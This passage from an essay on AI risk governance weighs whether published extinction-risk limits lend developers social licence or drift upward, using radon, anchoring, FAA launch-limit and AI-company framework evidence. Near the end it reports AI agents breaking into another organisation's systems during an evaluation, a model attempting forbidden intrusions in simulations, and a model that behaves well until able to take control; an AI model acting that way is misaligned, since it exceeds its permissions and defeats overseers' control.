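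If the home was far below the action level, the chart reduced perceived threat by about 2.2 points on a scale from 4 to 23. The drop was the same whether the radiation came from natural uranium or from illegally used nuclear waste, although the waste made readers much angrier. People who saw the chart were also less inclined to pay for repairs or move house. Without something to compare it with, a probability had little effect. Readers of the nuclear-waste story were not significantly calmer when their cancer risk was one in a million than when it was one in 100,000.

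For homes at twice the action level, the chart instead raised perceived threat by 1.9 points, almost as much as a tenfold increase in cancer risk did. An official level can therefore reduce public acceptance of a company if people can see that the company exceeds it.

The standard does not explain all of these effects, since the chart contained several other things. But earlier experiments by the same group had found that a recommended standard was one of the features that helped people match their concern to the danger. A more serious difference from extinction risk is that the reassured homeowners' radiation was 2,000 times below the action level, and a trusted university scientist had measured it. An AI developer's risk might be right at the limit, nobody can measure it, and the developer would often be vouching for itself. The New Jersey residents, who doubted the limits and worried about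 water that met them, are probably a better guide to how people would react.

### What a fine did to late parents

A published limit could also change how developers behave. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed a similar effect at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, but parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents at least ten minutes late. Those centres cancelled the fine twelve weeks later. The other four never had one.

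| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations, both of which fit the data. The contract had never specified what would happen to late parents, so they may have limited their lateness for fear of something drastic, such as the owner expelling their child. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

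In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), the same researchers repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again under the fine, most of all among families who had often been late before, and this time it rose significantly further once the fine ended. But a French city that later fined late parents got the opposite result. It had involved parents in planning the scheme, explained how lateness burdened the staff, and based the fine on the length of the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude children as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen.

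Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is the more worrying one for AI. A developer may hold back if it doesn't know what would make a government intervene. A published tolerance with a mild penalty would show the developer how far it could go, and withdrawing the tolerance later might not restore the developer's caution.

The parents are a poor model for the licence claim, though, because they correspond to the developers and the claim is about the public. The public corresponds to the teachers who had to stay late, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't report whether the teachers grew more tolerant. The fine was also a charge for each breach, which makes it more like Kim's pollution tax than her legal limit. Only the ten free minutes resembled a tolerance, and the published results give the number of late arrivals but not how many minutes late they were. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a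 large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and a rule that shut down any developer that exceeded the limit would amount to a very large fine.

### Who has to prove that a developer meets the limit?

Supporters of a tolerance can reply that a limit would take licence away from any developer that couldn't show it met the limit. If the limit were one in a million per year, probably no developer could. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to a large one. Extinction from AI has no comparable record and no reliable theory, so the essay calls forecasters' figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%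 among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting specialists.

A good track record wouldn't show whose estimate was right. The essay compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with one who gives the same figures but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. A limit of one in a million is well within the range where nobody can tell a good estimate from a bad one.

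The effect of this ignorance depends on who has to prove the case. If the developer must show that it meets the limit, the ignorance counts against it. Even the forecasting specialists' 0.38%, spread evenly to the end of the century, comes to nearly 50 in a million per year for AI as a whole. A developer would have to explain, without any data, why its own share was so much smaller. Until it could, the limit would work much like the halt that Scher and colleagues want.

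If the government must show that a developer exceeds the limit, the developer benefits from the same ignorance. Anthropic's draft bill put this burden on the government, since the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. The essay on AI probabilities lends this arrangement some support by arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the people who bear the risk could apply the same principle to the developer, arguing that if it endangers them on the basis of a reassuring guess, it also owes them a justification they could reasonably accept.

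Beck would expect experts to certify the number even if they didn't know it. By Kent's account, the collider dispute came close to that, since physicists' reassurances helped to win official authorisation. An AI developer whose business depended on passing could keep commissioning estimates until one came out below the limit. Nobody could check that estimate, but officials who didn't want to close the industry would have a strong incentive to accept it, and the developer would then have its licence.

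## Does a published number pull people's judgement towards it?

A developer that has won acceptance under one limit may later want a higher one. According to the drift claim, the published limit makes the increase easier, because people debating how much risk to allow will start from the number they already have. The claim relies on anchoring, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to danger.

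### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each question, they spun a wheel that produced a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the wheel's number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel's number was 10 and 45% when it was 65. Participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had no reason to think the number meant anything, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

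Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people adjust from the starting number but stop too soon. People can do the same with a number they have worked out themselves. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the full product from that result.

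The anchoring effect has replicated well. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, reproduced it on four questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago.

A regulator chooses its limit, presumably for a reason, whereas the number in the anchoring experiment came from spinning a wheel. People who move towards the regulator's limit may be taking expert advice, which is often sensible. If so, a critic could undo the effect by showing that the regulator had guessed. If the effect is pure anchoring, discrediting the limit may not help much, since the wheel's number influenced people who knew it was arbitrary.

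### Measuring the pull

Psychologists measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index, which is the difference between two groups' median answers divided by the difference between their anchors. For the wheel, it is

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36.

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors.

Here is an invented example about extinction. Researchers ask two groups what yearly chance of human extinction a government should allow. They first ask one group whether it should be higher or lower than one in a million, and the other whether it should be higher or lower than one in a thousand. The first group's median answer is one in 100,000 and the second group's is one in 10,000. The index is

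(0.0001 − 0.00001) / (0.001 − 0.000001) ≈ 0.09.

The second group would allow ten times as much risk as the first, or 820,000 expected deaths a year instead of 82,000. The ordinary index misleadingly makes this look like a weak effect because it subtracts one tiny probability from another. Comparing ratios makes more sense. The anchors differ by a factor of 1,000 (three powers of ten) and the answers by a factor of ten (one power), which gives an index of one third. This version suits extinction better because proposed limits run from Aaronson's 2% to Kent's one in 10¹⁵, but it can't include anyone who answers "zero".

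### 2%, or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that people's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how they are asked. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together forecasting specialists and experts on the risks. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause.

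In a follow-up survey, the institute asked the same sample again, but first gave ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

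The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000. In expected deaths, that is the difference between 164 million and about 270.

Anchoring on the examples could explain the fall, since most people probably don't think of lightning or future presidents when they fill in a percentage. But the institute also changed the format of the answer. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "1%" because it is the smallest whole percentage, and few people would write 0.000003%. "One in X" reminds people of lotteries, where X is often in the millions. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by giving one group the lightning example with percentages, and another group the "one in X" format with more common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

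Experts may have firmer views. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers were each asked one of three differently worded questions about extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. This suggests that the wording made little difference, but the researchers didn't get the lightning example or the "one in X" format, which together changed the graduates' answers a lot.

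These are all estimates of risk. A graduate who first writes 2% and later one in 30 million hasn't said how much risk to allow. Still, a regulator that consulted the public on a limit would have to choose a format, and people might set a far more lenient limit if asked for a percentage rather than odds.

A published limit could also directly affect people's estimates of the risk. Readers who see "one in a million" may assume AI is roughly that dangerous, although the figure is only a maximum and perhaps nobody knows whether developers meet it.

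Even readers who understand the limit may underestimate what it allows in total. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was one-tenth red, putting the marble back each time. The second bet has a slightly better chance of winning, 52%, but most people preferred the first. They seem to have started from the 10% chance on each draw and adjusted too little. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to make the same mistake about nuclear reactors, which can fail if any one of many parts fails.

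A limit set for each developer and each year makes it easy to underestimate the total risk. If ten developers each run a one-in-a-million risk every year for a century, the total chance of extinction is about one in a thousand. Someone who anchors on the published figure will probably guess much lower. That underestimate would help developers gain social licence, but it wouldn't by itself raise the limit.

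### How much risk do Australians say they would accept?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which 933 Australians were asked more directly about the risk they would tolerate. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025, so the 10% estimate in the news the following autumn can't have influenced the answers.

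In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year. An extinction risk of about one in 55 million per year would produce the same number of expected deaths (150 divided by a population of 8.2 billion). By that standard, a limit of one in a million is 55 times too lenient.

One answer in the survey implies a limit far below one in a million, while another is consistent with half the public accepting a 1% risk. If everybody answered both questions, at least 44% wanted aviation-level safety and also did not refuse the 1% gamble. They may not have been confused, since the gamble came with huge benefits and people who think about aircraft safety are unlikely to convert it into a probability of extinction. But it would be hard to identify either number as the risk that Australians really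 accept.

Noetel reports no comparison between people who saw different figures, so the survey can't measure anchoring. Each question also supplied its own figure. Respondents might find 0.5% modest just after reading about a 5% risk, but appalling just after a question about aircraft.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar problem with more ordinary AI failures. It proposes that regulators set acceptable failure rates for systems used in emergency response, collision avoidance and urgent medical decisions. There is no consensus on how often these systems may fail, and no accident record from which to derive one. The paper therefore calls for public deliberation that will "generate that consensus, not merely encode existing norms". If deliberation has to create the consensus, the figure that starts it could matter a great deal, because people would have no firm view of their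 own to set against it. The same is presumably true of a published probability of extinction.

### Banks that charged the legal maximum

A published number can also influence behaviour without changing anybody's opinion. If two people have to meet in New York but can't communicate, they will probably both go somewhere well known, such as Grand Central Station, because each expects the other to go there. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point.

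*Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) looked for this effect among American credit card issuers in the 1980s. Many states capped card interest rates. Legislators meant these ceilings to protect borrowers, but a ceiling could also help banks avoid competing. Banks would all earn more if they all charged a high rate, but the law forbids them to agree on one. If the state's maximum is, say, 18%, each bank can charge 18% and expect the others to do the same.

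Most issuers in the sample faced a ceiling, and well over half charged exactly that rate, according to an earlier version of *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*. This alone doesn't prove collusion, because an 18% ceiling would also hold the price down if competition would have led to a rate of 20%. Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to separate banks held back by the ceiling from banks that would have charged less if they had been competing, and found a statistically significant share in the second group. Tacit collusion was common in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the card market became more national. It was also less likely where the ceiling was higher, and more likely where fewer banks dominated the market.

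Evidence from other markets is mixed. Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* quotes a study of petrol prices in eight eastern Canadian cities between 1999 and 2007, which found higher prices where governments had introduced ceilings. The study suggested that the ceilings might have acted as focal points, but it had no data on individual firms to confirm collusion. Laboratory experiments have not found the effect. *Collusion through price ceilings* followed earlier failed attempts with experimental markets designed to give the effect the best possible chance. Collusion was as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and sellers mostly set the prices expected if each were pursuing its own profit.

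The credit card study suggests, by analogy, that AI developers might treat a limit as a target. A developer whose risk was one in ten million might let it rise to one in a million because its rivals were allowed that much. The actual risk would then increase, but the limit would stay the same. A number that has become a focal point tends not to change, because everyone is used to coordinating on it.

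The comparison also has a weakness that favours publishing a limit. Competition pushes card rates down, so banks need a focal point to keep them high. Competition between AI developers probably pushes risk up, because a company that stops to make its system safer may fall behind. Developers would therefore need a focal point only to hold back together, which Russell believes their heads would like to do. A published limit might provide one by setting a level of caution that each developer could expect the others to keep.

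Banks can easily see what their competitors charge, though, whereas no developer can see a rival's probability of causing extinction. Developers are more likely to converge on published figures, as Anthropic did when it took the thresholds in its draft bill from Californian law. Those thresholds had become an obvious choice because they already existed, and Anthropic didn't raise them when it copied them.

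### Which way would a limit move?

Anchoring pulls people's judgements towards a number, whether they start above or below it. A published limit of one in a million should therefore lower the risk that somebody will accept if they would otherwise have tolerated 10%. It should also raise the risk accepted by somebody who would have said zero, unless that person regards human survival as a sacred value and refuses to bargain over it.

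Anchoring alone also can't keep a limit rising. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people who had never seen a limit would choose one in 10,000 per year. A government publishes a different limit and every few years asks the public for a new one. Each time, anchoring moves each person's answer a third of the way from their own figure towards the current limit, measured in powers of ten. The median answer becomes the next limit.

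| | Strict first limit | Lenient first limit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| After one review | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| After two reviews | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| After three reviews | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 8,400 |

The strict limit rises and the lenient one falls towards one in 10,000, and neither passes it. Anchoring only slows them down. Without it, the first review would set both limits at one in 10,000. Someone who watched only the strict limit would see it rise more than eightyfold and might blame anchoring, but it rises because the public was more tolerant than the government from the start.

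A limit will rise beyond what people would originally have accepted only if something else changes. People might accept a higher figure as they get used to living with the risk, or developers rather than the public might do most of the negotiating in the review. Developers could open by asking for 1% and settle for one in 10,000. Anchoring would then help raise the limit, but the anchor would be the developers' demand rather than the published number. Campaigners could use the same tactic to lower the limit, since opening with Kent's one in 10¹⁵ would make one in a million look reckless.

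A limit on the probability of extinction may be easier to raise when it is very small, since some readers in the radon experiment reacted much the same to one in a million as to one in 100,000. If voters react the same way, a government could allow ten times as many expected deaths without much protest. It could also tighten the limit tenfold without much thanks, so voters' indifference leads to a higher limit only if the people pushing for an increase have more influence than those resisting it.

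Researchers could test the drift claim by running such reviews as an experiment. They would randomly assign some people to see a current limit of one in a million, others to see one in 100, and a control group to see no limit. Everyone would choose a new limit in the "one in X" format, with "no risk at all" as an option, and each group's median would become the current limit for a fresh group. A second version would ask the same people again over several months, to find out whether they get used to the risk, and a third would add a developer's request for a higher limit. If anchoring is the only effect, the series that start at one in a million and one in 100 should both end up near the control group's answer. The drift claim would hold only if the series that starts at one in a million rose above that answer.

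## Do published risk limits rise over time?

Until somebody runs such reviews as an experiment, the best evidence on the drift claim is what has happened to existing limits. Supporters and critics can each find an example that suits them, so it helps to decide first what would count as evidence for or against it.

### What counts as a rise

A fair comparison uses old and new limits that cover the same quantity, the same group of people and the same period. Comparing a limit per rocket launch with a limit per year reveals little, as does comparing a limit for X-ray technicians with one for schoolchildren. The comparison also has to consider more than the published figure, because a regulator can merge several limits into one or change how companies calculate their risk.

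If a regulator raises a limit because research has shown the hazard to be milder than people feared, the public may be running no more risk than before. Critics of published limits worry instead that people will agree to more of a danger that has stayed the same.

The drift claim is true only if publishing the number also caused the rise. Showing this would require finding a similar hazard with no published limit and showing that people's tolerance of it rose more slowly. Such pairs of hazards are rare in the historical record.

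### The American limit on rocket launches

The clearest case of a numeric risk limit rising comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States and limits the expected number of public casualties from each one. The old rule set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from a distant explosion. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined.

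| Limit per launch | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties from any one hazard | 30 in a million | No separate limit |
| Expected casualties from all three hazards | 90 in a million (three limits of 30) | 100 in a million |
| The same total, allowing for rounding | 90 in a million | 149 in a million |
| Chance of harm to any one person, per hazard | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

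The new rule raised the permitted risk, although the size of the increase depends on the rocket. Every launch that met the old rule would also meet the new one, and some launches that would have failed now pass. For example, a launch that poses a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two hazards would have broken the old limit on debris and needed a waiver, but it passes under the new rule. The three old limits of 30 add up to 90, so a launch that spreads its risk evenly over the three hazards can now pose only 11% more risk. A launch whose risk comes entirely from debris can be more than three times as dangerous as before.

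The FAA wrote its new limit as 1 × 10⁻⁴, with one significant figure. This raised the limit in practice, because anything up to 149 in a million rounds down to it. The risk-analysis firm ACTA objected in a comment that the difference between 100 and 149 was "real and significant", and that the FAA was in effect allowing 50% more risk than the Air Force and NASA did.

The FAA replied that nobody can calculate these risks precisely enough for the difference to mean anything. The Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches, and valid methods still gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failing on the next launch. For a new rocket that has flown twice without failing, the standard method gives a failure probability of 28%, and there is about a one-in-five chance that the true figure is at least double that.

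This is a good reason to distrust the last digit, but it doesn't explain why the launch company should get the benefit of the doubt. An estimate of 149 might really be 100, but it might also be 200. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which would have kept a single significant figure and stopped launches at about 95 in a million. The FAA rejected it because a cut-off there would still imply more precision than the estimates had. Yet in its own economic analysis, the FAA treated the range between 90 and 149 as meaningful. It estimated that the new rule would save $8.3 million to $16.7 million, mostly because launches in that range would no longer need a waiver.

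If a government limited the risk of extinction to one in a million, wrote the limit as 1 × 10⁻⁶ and rounded as the FAA does, it would allow a risk of up to 1.49 in a million, which adds about 4,000 expected deaths a year.

The new rule also allowed more total risk from vehicles that return to Earth, because it gave launch and reentry separate limits of 100 in a million each. The old rules had applied one limit to both phases combined. Neither new limit covers a vehicle that stops working in orbit and later falls at random, because Congress lets the FAA license only deliberate reentries.

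### Why the launch limit went up

The FAA had taken its original figure from the Air Force. The Air Force had carried out more than 5,000 launches under a limit of 30 in a million when it decided in 2010 that it could safely move to 100 in a million for all three hazards. NASA adopted 100 in the same year. The FAA was then holding private companies to a stricter standard than the government applied to its own rockets, and some commercial flights that NASA wanted to send to the International Space Station could not meet the FAA's limit.

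FAA officials denied that they were relying on a run of successful launches. They cited the law, which requires them to regulate launches "only to the extent necessary" to protect the public, and concluded that the data did not justify being stricter than the Air Force and NASA. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the lower limit. The same law also makes the FAA responsible for promoting commercial launches.

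The Air Force's record of 5,000 safe launches is consistent with an expected 30 casualties per million launches and with 100, so it can't show that either was the true level. At 30 per million, the expected total over 5,000 launches is 0.15 casualties, and the chance of hurting nobody is 86% (assuming that any accident hurts one person). At 100 per million, the expected total is 0.5, and the chance of hurting nobody is still 61%.

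Orbital Sciences, a launch company, asked the FAA to raise its limit on the risk to any one person to the highest risk that any member of the public had already faced in an American launch. The FAA refused. It pointed out that a few thousand launches without a casualty are what one would expect at a risk of one in a million, so they are not evidence that a higher risk would be safe.

Orbital Sciences made the same proposal for the public as a whole. If the FAA had agreed, any exception it granted could have become the next limit. Blue Origin, another launch company, asked for 1,000 in a million, ten times the limit the FAA adopted. It noted that government launch sites had granted waivers for risks that high, and argued that a rule should match what officials do in practice. The FAA replied that a limit for ordinary use should be lower than what might be tolerable in unusual circumstances.

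Anchoring explains this poorly. The FAA moved from one Air Force figure to another, and it kept the figure it had proposed two years earlier even though the companies demanded much higher ones. If anything, publishing the figure of 100 kept the limit down, because officials could cite it against Blue Origin.

Waivers are a better clue to which limits rise. The FAA had repeatedly waived the limit for the public as a whole, and that was the limit it raised. According to XCOR, a third launch company, the FAA had never waived the limit for individuals, which stayed at one in a million. Two cases in one document don't establish a general pattern, but it makes sense that officials who have approved enough exceptions would begin to see the limit as out of line with normal practice.

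The FAA also published numerical limits for ships and aircraft without changing the protection it required. Its old rule gave no figures and required companies to match the protection that government launch sites gave ships and aircraft. The new rule sets the limits those sites were using in 2006, which are a one in 100,000 chance that dangerous debris hits a ship and a one in a million chance that it hits an aircraft.

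### Limits that came down

Exposure limits for radiation and lead have fallen over time. Authorities have tightened the radiation limits for workers and the public since the early days of X-rays, and American health officials have repeatedly lowered the level of lead in a child's blood at which they step in. This suggests that publishing a limit is not enough to make it rise.

Researchers kept finding harm at exposures that officials had once considered acceptable. The victims were identifiable, so researchers could compare their cancers or test scores with those of less exposed people. Compliance also became easier as hospitals learned to take X-ray images with smaller doses and industry found substitutes for lead in petrol and paint.

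These histories are weaker evidence against the drift claim than they seem, because a dose limit fixes how much of something may reach a person rather than setting a numeric tolerance for risk. The estimated probability of harm at that dose depends on what scientists currently believe. Suppose an authority allows five units of radiation a year, and researchers then discover that each unit is five times as dangerous as everyone thought. If the authority cuts the limit to one unit, people face the same risk that it previously believed it was allowing. Its tolerance hasn't changed, although the limit has fallen by 80%. To show that tolerance has fallen, a historian would have to compare the probabilities officials had in mind before and after the change.

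Dose limits can also loosen quickly. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan's government let schools in the region open at radiation levels well above the usual limit for the public, then backed down after parents protested. The usual limit had become harder to obey, since doing so would have meant closing schools or moving families, but a given dose was no less harmful than before. This was an emergency standard, so it is doubtful evidence that permanent limits drift upwards. The parents' success also shows that a published limit can be useful, because they could demand a return to the stricter one.

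Choosing a few cases like these invites bias. Critics will remember limits that regulators relaxed under pressure, while supporters will remember limits that were tightened, such as the one for lead. Limits that never changed are easy to overlook, although the FAA's limit for individuals suggests that they may be common. A proper test would list every numeric limit in force in some past year, perhaps using the ones that Koessler and colleagues collected, and track each one to the present, including any waivers. The cases here can show what makes a limit rise or fall, but not how often either happens.

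### How Anthropic's promises changed

AI companies' safety frameworks state no probability of harm, so they help to separate the effect of publishing a number from that of making a promise that later becomes inconvenient. If commitments drift because they contain a published tolerance, these frameworks should have held steady.

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The company had also promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

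Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to competition. The old policy committed the company to keeping risk at acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. But the danger to society depends on all developers together, and if a careful one stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it loosened its promise because it expected to face it.

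The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it promises to match their precautions. If some rivals are close behind and careless, it doesn't firmly promise to stop, but says it would strongly consider a pause.

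Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitments as depending on other companies, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

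On the other hand, GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and the new policy added duties that the old one lacked. Most of the earlier and later revisions were also mixed:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that can speed up AI research | Stricter |
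| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help a state build weapons of mass destruction | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause replaced by promises that depend on rivals | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular public reports on the overall level of risk | Stricter |
| April 2026 | The trust that oversees the company can demand an outside review | Stricter |
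| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Looser |

The promise to pause mattered more than the rest of the table put together, because it was the only item that could have stopped the company from building a model. Counting the rows would therefore be misleading.

The change to the testing interval resembles the FAA's waivers. In its notes on the revisions, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also promised to test with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in computing power, and admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. The next version of the policy doubled the interval and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had sensible reasons, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody knew how to predict the margin reliably.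 But a company that can rewrite a rule it can't meet will usually find a sensible reason to do so.

A company that sets its own rule can change it quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and its board approves each change. The FAA took six years to follow the Air Force in raising its launch risk limit from 30 to 100 in a million, because American law requires it to publish a proposal and invite comments before changing a requirement. Anthropic's promise, unlike the launch limit, was not a number, but it was easier to change because Anthropic had made the promise and could release itself from it.

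### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a procedure for lowering its own requirements. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A "High" model makes existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and a "Critical" model could open an unprecedented one. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it promises them during development too.

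Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must then announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

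These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes acknowledge, and the duty to announce the change is valuable. Their weakness is that the minimum level of OpenAI's safeguards depends on other developers. If the least careful developer drops its safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own to just above that developer's level. A third company with a similar clause could then adjust to OpenAI. Each step might pass the test of not meaningfully increasing the risk, because the first rival has already caused most of the increase. If every adjustment raised the overall risk by 5%, and everyone dismissed that as too little to matter, the risk would be 63% higher after ten adjustments.

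This drift happens without any published probability, and a rival's conduct causes it. A numeric tolerance for each developer's total risk would at least give outsiders a fixed standard, provided nobody could revise it whenever a competitor misbehaved. Anthropic's policy allows the company to make a similar argument, that its own models add little to a danger others have already created. But the board and the oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on that argument, and the company promises to admit when the absolute risk is significant.

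Other changes in OpenAI's framework are harder to classify. The 2023 version had four risk levels. The 2025 version dropped "Low" and "Medium", which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes this as a loss, because the lower levels had helped outsiders think about how dangerous a model was before it reached High. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and gave AI self-improvement its own category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one, but points out that the parts on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

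### The first Critical model

By August 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Separately, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

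OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller ones continued. It cut off risky experiments from the internet and extended its automatic monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also announced a revision of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this revision began as OpenAI's models approached or reached the critical thresholds in the existing document, which mostly dated from 2023.

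The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after first deciding that it might be Critical.

A capability threshold doesn't set how much risk is allowed, so releasing a model that crosses a former red line doesn't necessarily show that the risk limit has drifted upward. A more capable model with better protection can be safer than a weaker one without it. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a simulation of the conditions behind the incident, the predecessor tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of tests and Astra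 in none. OpenAI also based its decision on its own safeguards, not on a rival's actions.

It is therefore impossible to tell whether OpenAI now tolerates more risk than it did in 2025. "Sufficiently minimize" appears in both the framework and the announcement, and could cover a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion. The FAA's critics could calculate that a launch company had gained 11%, 50% or 233% and argue about whether that was justified, but OpenAI's critics have no figures to compare.

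### Which pressures would act on an extinction limit?

Exposure limits for hazards such as radiation and lead came down mainly because epidemiologists could count the people harmed at permitted levels and report the results to regulators. A limit on extinction risk that was too lenient could not be corrected this way, because nobody would survive an extinction to collect the evidence.

A series of smaller disasters might push a limit down long before anyone died. The Hugging Face incident killed no one, yet it led OpenAI to stop some of its training and accept what it called "great cost and delays". But this depends on the route to extinction producing warnings, and on people recognising them. Engineers who tighten the isolation of their test systems after a break-in have dealt with that kind of break-in, but they may have done very little about a model that behaves well until it has the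 chance to take control.

Compliance is also unlikely to become easy soon. Nobody has found a safer substitute for a system more capable than its makers, as unleaded petrol was for leaded, and a developer that slows down may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Anthropic relaxed its central promise for this reason before the feared situation had arisen. The same pressure would apply to a numerical risk limit, particularly one a company had set for itself.

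Public opinion could work against raising the limit. The people at risk from radiation were at first mostly patients and workers, whereas extinction threatens everybody, including legislators and the owners of AI companies. The polls in autumn 2026 found that most Americans already want AI development to slow down or stop. But they could resist a higher limit only if they heard about it beforehand, as the launch companies and their critics did.

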